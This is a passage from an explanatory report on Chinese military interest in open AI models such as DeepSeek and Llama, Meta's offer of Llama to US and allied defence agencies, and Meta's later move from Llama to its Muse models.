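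The PLA continued to seek AI models after the hearing. In an October 2025 review, Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that called for DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) counted dozens of documents about DeepSeek use over six months, a small number on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. It attributes DeepSeek's appeal partly to "algorithmic sovereignty", China's wish not to depend on foreign technology. A Chinese model that runs on Chinese chips serves that aim better than Llama.

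Some of these uses are closer to weapons than anything in the 2024 story. Reuters described a Norinco military vehicle powered by DeepSeek and a university patent for using DeepSeek's models to direct drone swarms. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* cites a PLA request for a cyber training system that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". But tenders and patents show what the PLA wants, and Reuters could not establish whether all the products existed.

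By 2026 there were more Chinese models to choose from. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published that November. According to this summary, the PLA has explored Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models, as well as DeepSeek and Qwen, for writing software on isolated networks. Cheung (2026) reports in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* that Chinese military journals publish work one to two years after it is done, so research papers are a poorer guide to current practice.

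Llama's weights may nevertheless have stayed in use under DeepSeek's name. McFaul and Bresnick found that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen advanced Nvidia chips to research electromagnetic and infrared modelling with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. The only 70B DeepSeek model was the distilled version built on Llama, so the laboratory probably meant that one.

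## Meta's offer of Llama to US defence agencies

On 4 November 2024, three days after Reuters published its story about ChatBIT, Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies could use Llama. The company presented Llama as an American asset in a contest with China, but five months later Wynn-Williams told the Senate that Llama had helped DeepSeek and other Chinese AI.

### Who gained access

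Meta announced the offer in a blog post, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, by Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then its president of global affairs. Clegg offered Llama to US government agencies and to the private companies supporting their work. He named 14 partners, including the arms maker Lockheed Martin, the defence technology firms Anduril and Palantir, and the cloud providers Amazon and Microsoft. NDTV reported that a Meta spokesperson had confirmed that similar agencies and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would also have access. These countries and the United States form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

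Clegg gave three main examples of what the partners were doing:

- Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents, so that technicians could diagnose faults faster.
- Scale AI was fine-tuning Llama for tasks such as planning operations and finding adversaries' weaknesses.
- Lockheed Martin was using Llama to write code, analyse data and improve business processes.

Scale AI's work was the closest to combat. The company fine-tuned Llama 3 to make a model called Defense Llama and demonstrated it to a reporter the same day, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama' large language model for national security users* (2024). Dan Tadross, who ran the company's federal business, said that ordinary models refuse many questions about warfare, and that an officer told to seek a diplomatic solution in the middle of an exercise will "slam the laptop closed". Scale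 AI therefore trained Llama on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy, and used human feedback to match the tone prescribed in intelligence agencies' style guides.

In the demonstration, Defense Llama was asked which munition would destroy a hardened structure with the least damage to a nearby civilian building. It gave a long answer about the factors to consider, while another commercial model declined to answer. The example shows that Scale AI had reduced the model's refusals, but not that the advice was sound.

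ChatBIT's developers had used the same basic method, fine-tuning Llama on military text. Meyer observed that Meta was now letting American contractors do roughly what the Chinese researchers had done without permission.

The American agencies could already download Llama like anyone else. Meta's offer mainly gave them permission to use it, along with partners who could install it on secure networks. NDTV reported that Meta kept no control over how the agencies used the model.

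### The exception to the ban on military use

Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes* describes the offer as an exception to Meta's acceptable use policy, which forbade military use. Assaad (2024) wrote in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* that the decision appeared to contravene the policy. But Meta wrote the policy and can waive it for users it chooses.

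Meta kept the ban on military use in its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers models it released in 2025. The clause also covers activities subject to American arms export rules, and it contains no exemption for American forces. The Llama 3 policy on Meta's website still had the ban in August 2026.

Meta instead grants exceptions case by case. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, it invites government agencies, their partners and others to write in if the policy forbids what they want to do, and promises to consider each request. Meta does not list the exceptions it has granted, so outsiders cannot tell from the licence which military users have permission.

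### Whether the Reuters report prompted the offer

The timing made some people suspicious. Gizmodo's *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* suggested that Meta's sudden turn to defence contractors might be related to the Reuters story.

However, Meta was already promoting Llama to the government before the story appeared. On 30 October, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was "working with the public sector to adopt Llama across the US government", according to Meta's transcript (2024). This suggests that the offer to defence agencies was not a response to the story, but it is not conclusive. He did not mention defence, and Meta may already have known about the story, since Reuters had asked it for comment before publishing.

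The projects themselves are better evidence. DefenseScoop reported that Tadross's company had worked on Defense Llama "over the last year" and that some military commands were already using it on classified networks. Meta released Llama 3 only in April 2024, so work on that model can't have taken a full year, but it clearly took more than three days. Lockheed Martin (2024) announced that it had built Llama into a text analysis tool that over 40,000 of its employees were already using. Meyer also doubted that Meta could have assembled so many partnerships in a couple of days.

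Meta had other reasons to make the announcement that autumn. The Biden administration had issued a national security memorandum on AI in October, with new directives for the Pentagon and other agencies. Two other AI companies made similar moves, though neither had to respond to a story like the one about ChatBIT. OpenAI announced a limited partnership with the Pentagon on the same day as Meta's announcement, and *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* describes how Anthropic offered its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies at around the same time.

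The Reuters report may still have influenced how Meta presented the offer. Two people with knowledge of the company told Deccan Herald's source that executives feared harsh regulation of open-source AI, and that the report had heightened those fears. Clegg's post doesn't mention ChatBIT, but it warns about Chinese open models.

Meta is not known to have said when it made the decision. Clegg wrote only that the company was "pleased to confirm" the offer. Most likely Meta had decided before the story came out, and the story affected at most the wording or date of the announcement.

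Scale AI, in which Meta was an investor, was adapting Llama for military use while Meta's published policy still forbade it. Meta had presumably either given permission privately or chosen not to enforce the ban.

### Meta's case for an American open standard

In arguing for the offer, Clegg wrote that as open models improve and spread, a global standard is likely to emerge, as happened with the operating systems Linux and Android, "whether the United States engages or not". He expected that standard to become part of infrastructure, manufacturing and finance around the world. China was investing heavily in its own open models, so he thought the United States should make sure the winning standard was American. He argued that government use of Llama would help to establish it.

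The comparison with Android is questionable because language models are often much easier to switch between than operating systems. Programs written for one operating system may not run on another, but the same software can run many language models, which take in and produce text. PLA buyers turned to DeepSeek soon after R1 came out, even though PLA researchers had already worked with Llama, so being first with an open model did not give Meta a lasting advantage.

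Clegg also wanted the standard to rest on openness and transparency. Meyer pointed out that Llama did not meet the new definition of open-source AI from the Open Source Initiative, which looks after the term, because Meta withheld its training data and restricted how people could use the model. The ban on military use was one of those restrictions, so a model that met the definition could not have excluded the PLA even on paper.

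A more serious problem is that publishing weights helps rivals as much as allies. Meta can permit the Pentagon to use Llama and forbid the PLA, but both can download the same file. A Chinese military laboratory that breaks the licence has much less to fear from a lawsuit than an American contractor does. Before November 2024, the licence's ban on military use was therefore a greater obstacle to the American military than to the Chinese one. The exception removed that disadvantage, but it did not give the United States a model that China lacked. Any American advantage had to come from what was added to Llama, such as classified data, better chips or skilled contractors.

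Meta replied, in its statement about ChatBIT, that Chinese companies were releasing their own open models at least as fast as American companies. If so, withholding Llama would deprive American users of a model without depriving the PLA of much. This argument is strong for 2025 and later, when the PLA turned mainly to DeepSeek and Qwen, but weaker for 2023, because two of the Chinese alternatives, Yi and DeepSeek's first model, drew on Llama.

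McCaul wanted Congress to pass the ENFORCE Act to keep China from getting American AI, but new export controls could only have affected later releases, not the Llama models already in circulation.

### What the offer implies about China

The offer is not evidence that Meta helped DeepSeek. Meta made the offer eleven weeks before DeepSeek released R1, and it concerned who could use Llama, not how anyone had trained another model.

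The offer weakens one of Meta's defences over ChatBIT. The company called the role of an outdated Llama model irrelevant, then promoted Llama to the American military for planning operations. The two positions are compatible, because ChatBIT's developers almost certainly used the first Llama and Scale AI used Llama 3. But Chinese researchers could also download Llama 3. If Scale AI could make it useful to soldiers by fine-tuning it, a capable Chinese team could probably do the same. This makes it more plausible that China gained a military benefit from Llama, but does not show that it did.

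Clegg's post is also relevant to Wynn-Williams's suggestion that Meta gains from having a Chinese rival. It shows that Meta was presenting itself as the American alternative to Chinese open models before R1 appeared. This supports her description of Meta's lobbying, but not her claim that Llama helped DeepSeek.

### Use by American and allied forces

In September 2025, Meta extended the offer to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer and Wynn-Williams's former superior at Facebook, announced the extension. He wrote in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* that Meta would consider adding more countries in consultation with the US government. Days earlier, Meta had announced that Llama would be accessible to all US government agencies, according to MediaPost's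 *Meta Makes Its AI Models Available To US Military, Government Allies*.

By then Meta could cite several uses of Llama. The most substantial was SOFChat, a platform that the start-up Legion Intelligence built with US Special Operations Command. Meta (2025) claims that SOFChat lets special operations forces write intelligence reports 18 times faster and process video nine times faster. It does not explain how these gains were measured or say whether the reports were as good.

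Other projects were more modest. EdgeRunner AI built a Llama-based model that runs offline on an ordinary laptop, for tasks such as translation and working out how much food and water a unit needs. Lockheed Martin's engineers used Llama as a virtual expert on a government flight simulation system, and it helped them write code compatible with that system. The Army was running a pilot with Meta to speed up routine repairs.

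These examples come from Meta, which has an interest in advertising them. Even so, the evidence that American forces use Llama is stronger than the evidence that the PLA does, since Reuters found no sign that the PLA had deployed ChatBIT. Secrecy may explain part of the difference, because the PLA has no reason to publicise its use of a model whose licence forbids it.

### From Llama to Muse

In 2026, Meta moved away from the policy Clegg had defended. Its first new model in a year, Muse Spark, was closed. *Life After Llama* describes this as a pivot from the Llama strategy.

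Meta nevertheless continued to argue for open weights. On 24 July it signed an industry letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had 25 signatories at first. A later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 200, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The signatories ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models, which they say would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas.

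The letter concedes the main point of the objection to Llama, that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models comparable to their attackers'. This is a reasonable argument about cybersecurity, where the same model can help find a flaw and fix it. The argument does less to answer the worry about foreign armed forces, which the letter does not discuss. The letter also does not mention China, the rival at the centre of Clegg's case.

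The signatories also defend distillation as a normal technique, but accept that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern. Meta had already relaxed its own rules on distillation. Its licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade using the models' answers to train other AI models, but from Llama 3.1 onwards Meta allows it if the developer credits Llama.

Meta began publishing weights again in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a personal computer. Meta trained Glimmer on the outputs of its closed model, Muse Spark, so Glimmer gained some of Spark's abilities. According to *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026), Glimmer has an Apache 2.0 licence. The standard text of that licence does not restrict what people use the material for, so, unlike Llama's, it would not prohibit a PLA laboratory from using the model.

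On 15 October, Meta released the weights of a much larger model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. The model can run on two powerful desktop computers. Meta gave it extra safety training and says it met the company's thresholds for release. The licence has limited commercial terms, and the announcement does not mention military use.

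Muse Spark Open is the open version of Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had released version 1.3 by early September and would not say whether it would publish those weights. Meta also wants to keep its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

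Meta now publishes some capable models but keeps its best ones closed. Both its rivals and the American and allied users on whose behalf Clegg made his case therefore get less than they would if Meta published everything. Five weeks after the release of Muse Spark Open, the two House committees still saw no competitive American alternative to China's open models.
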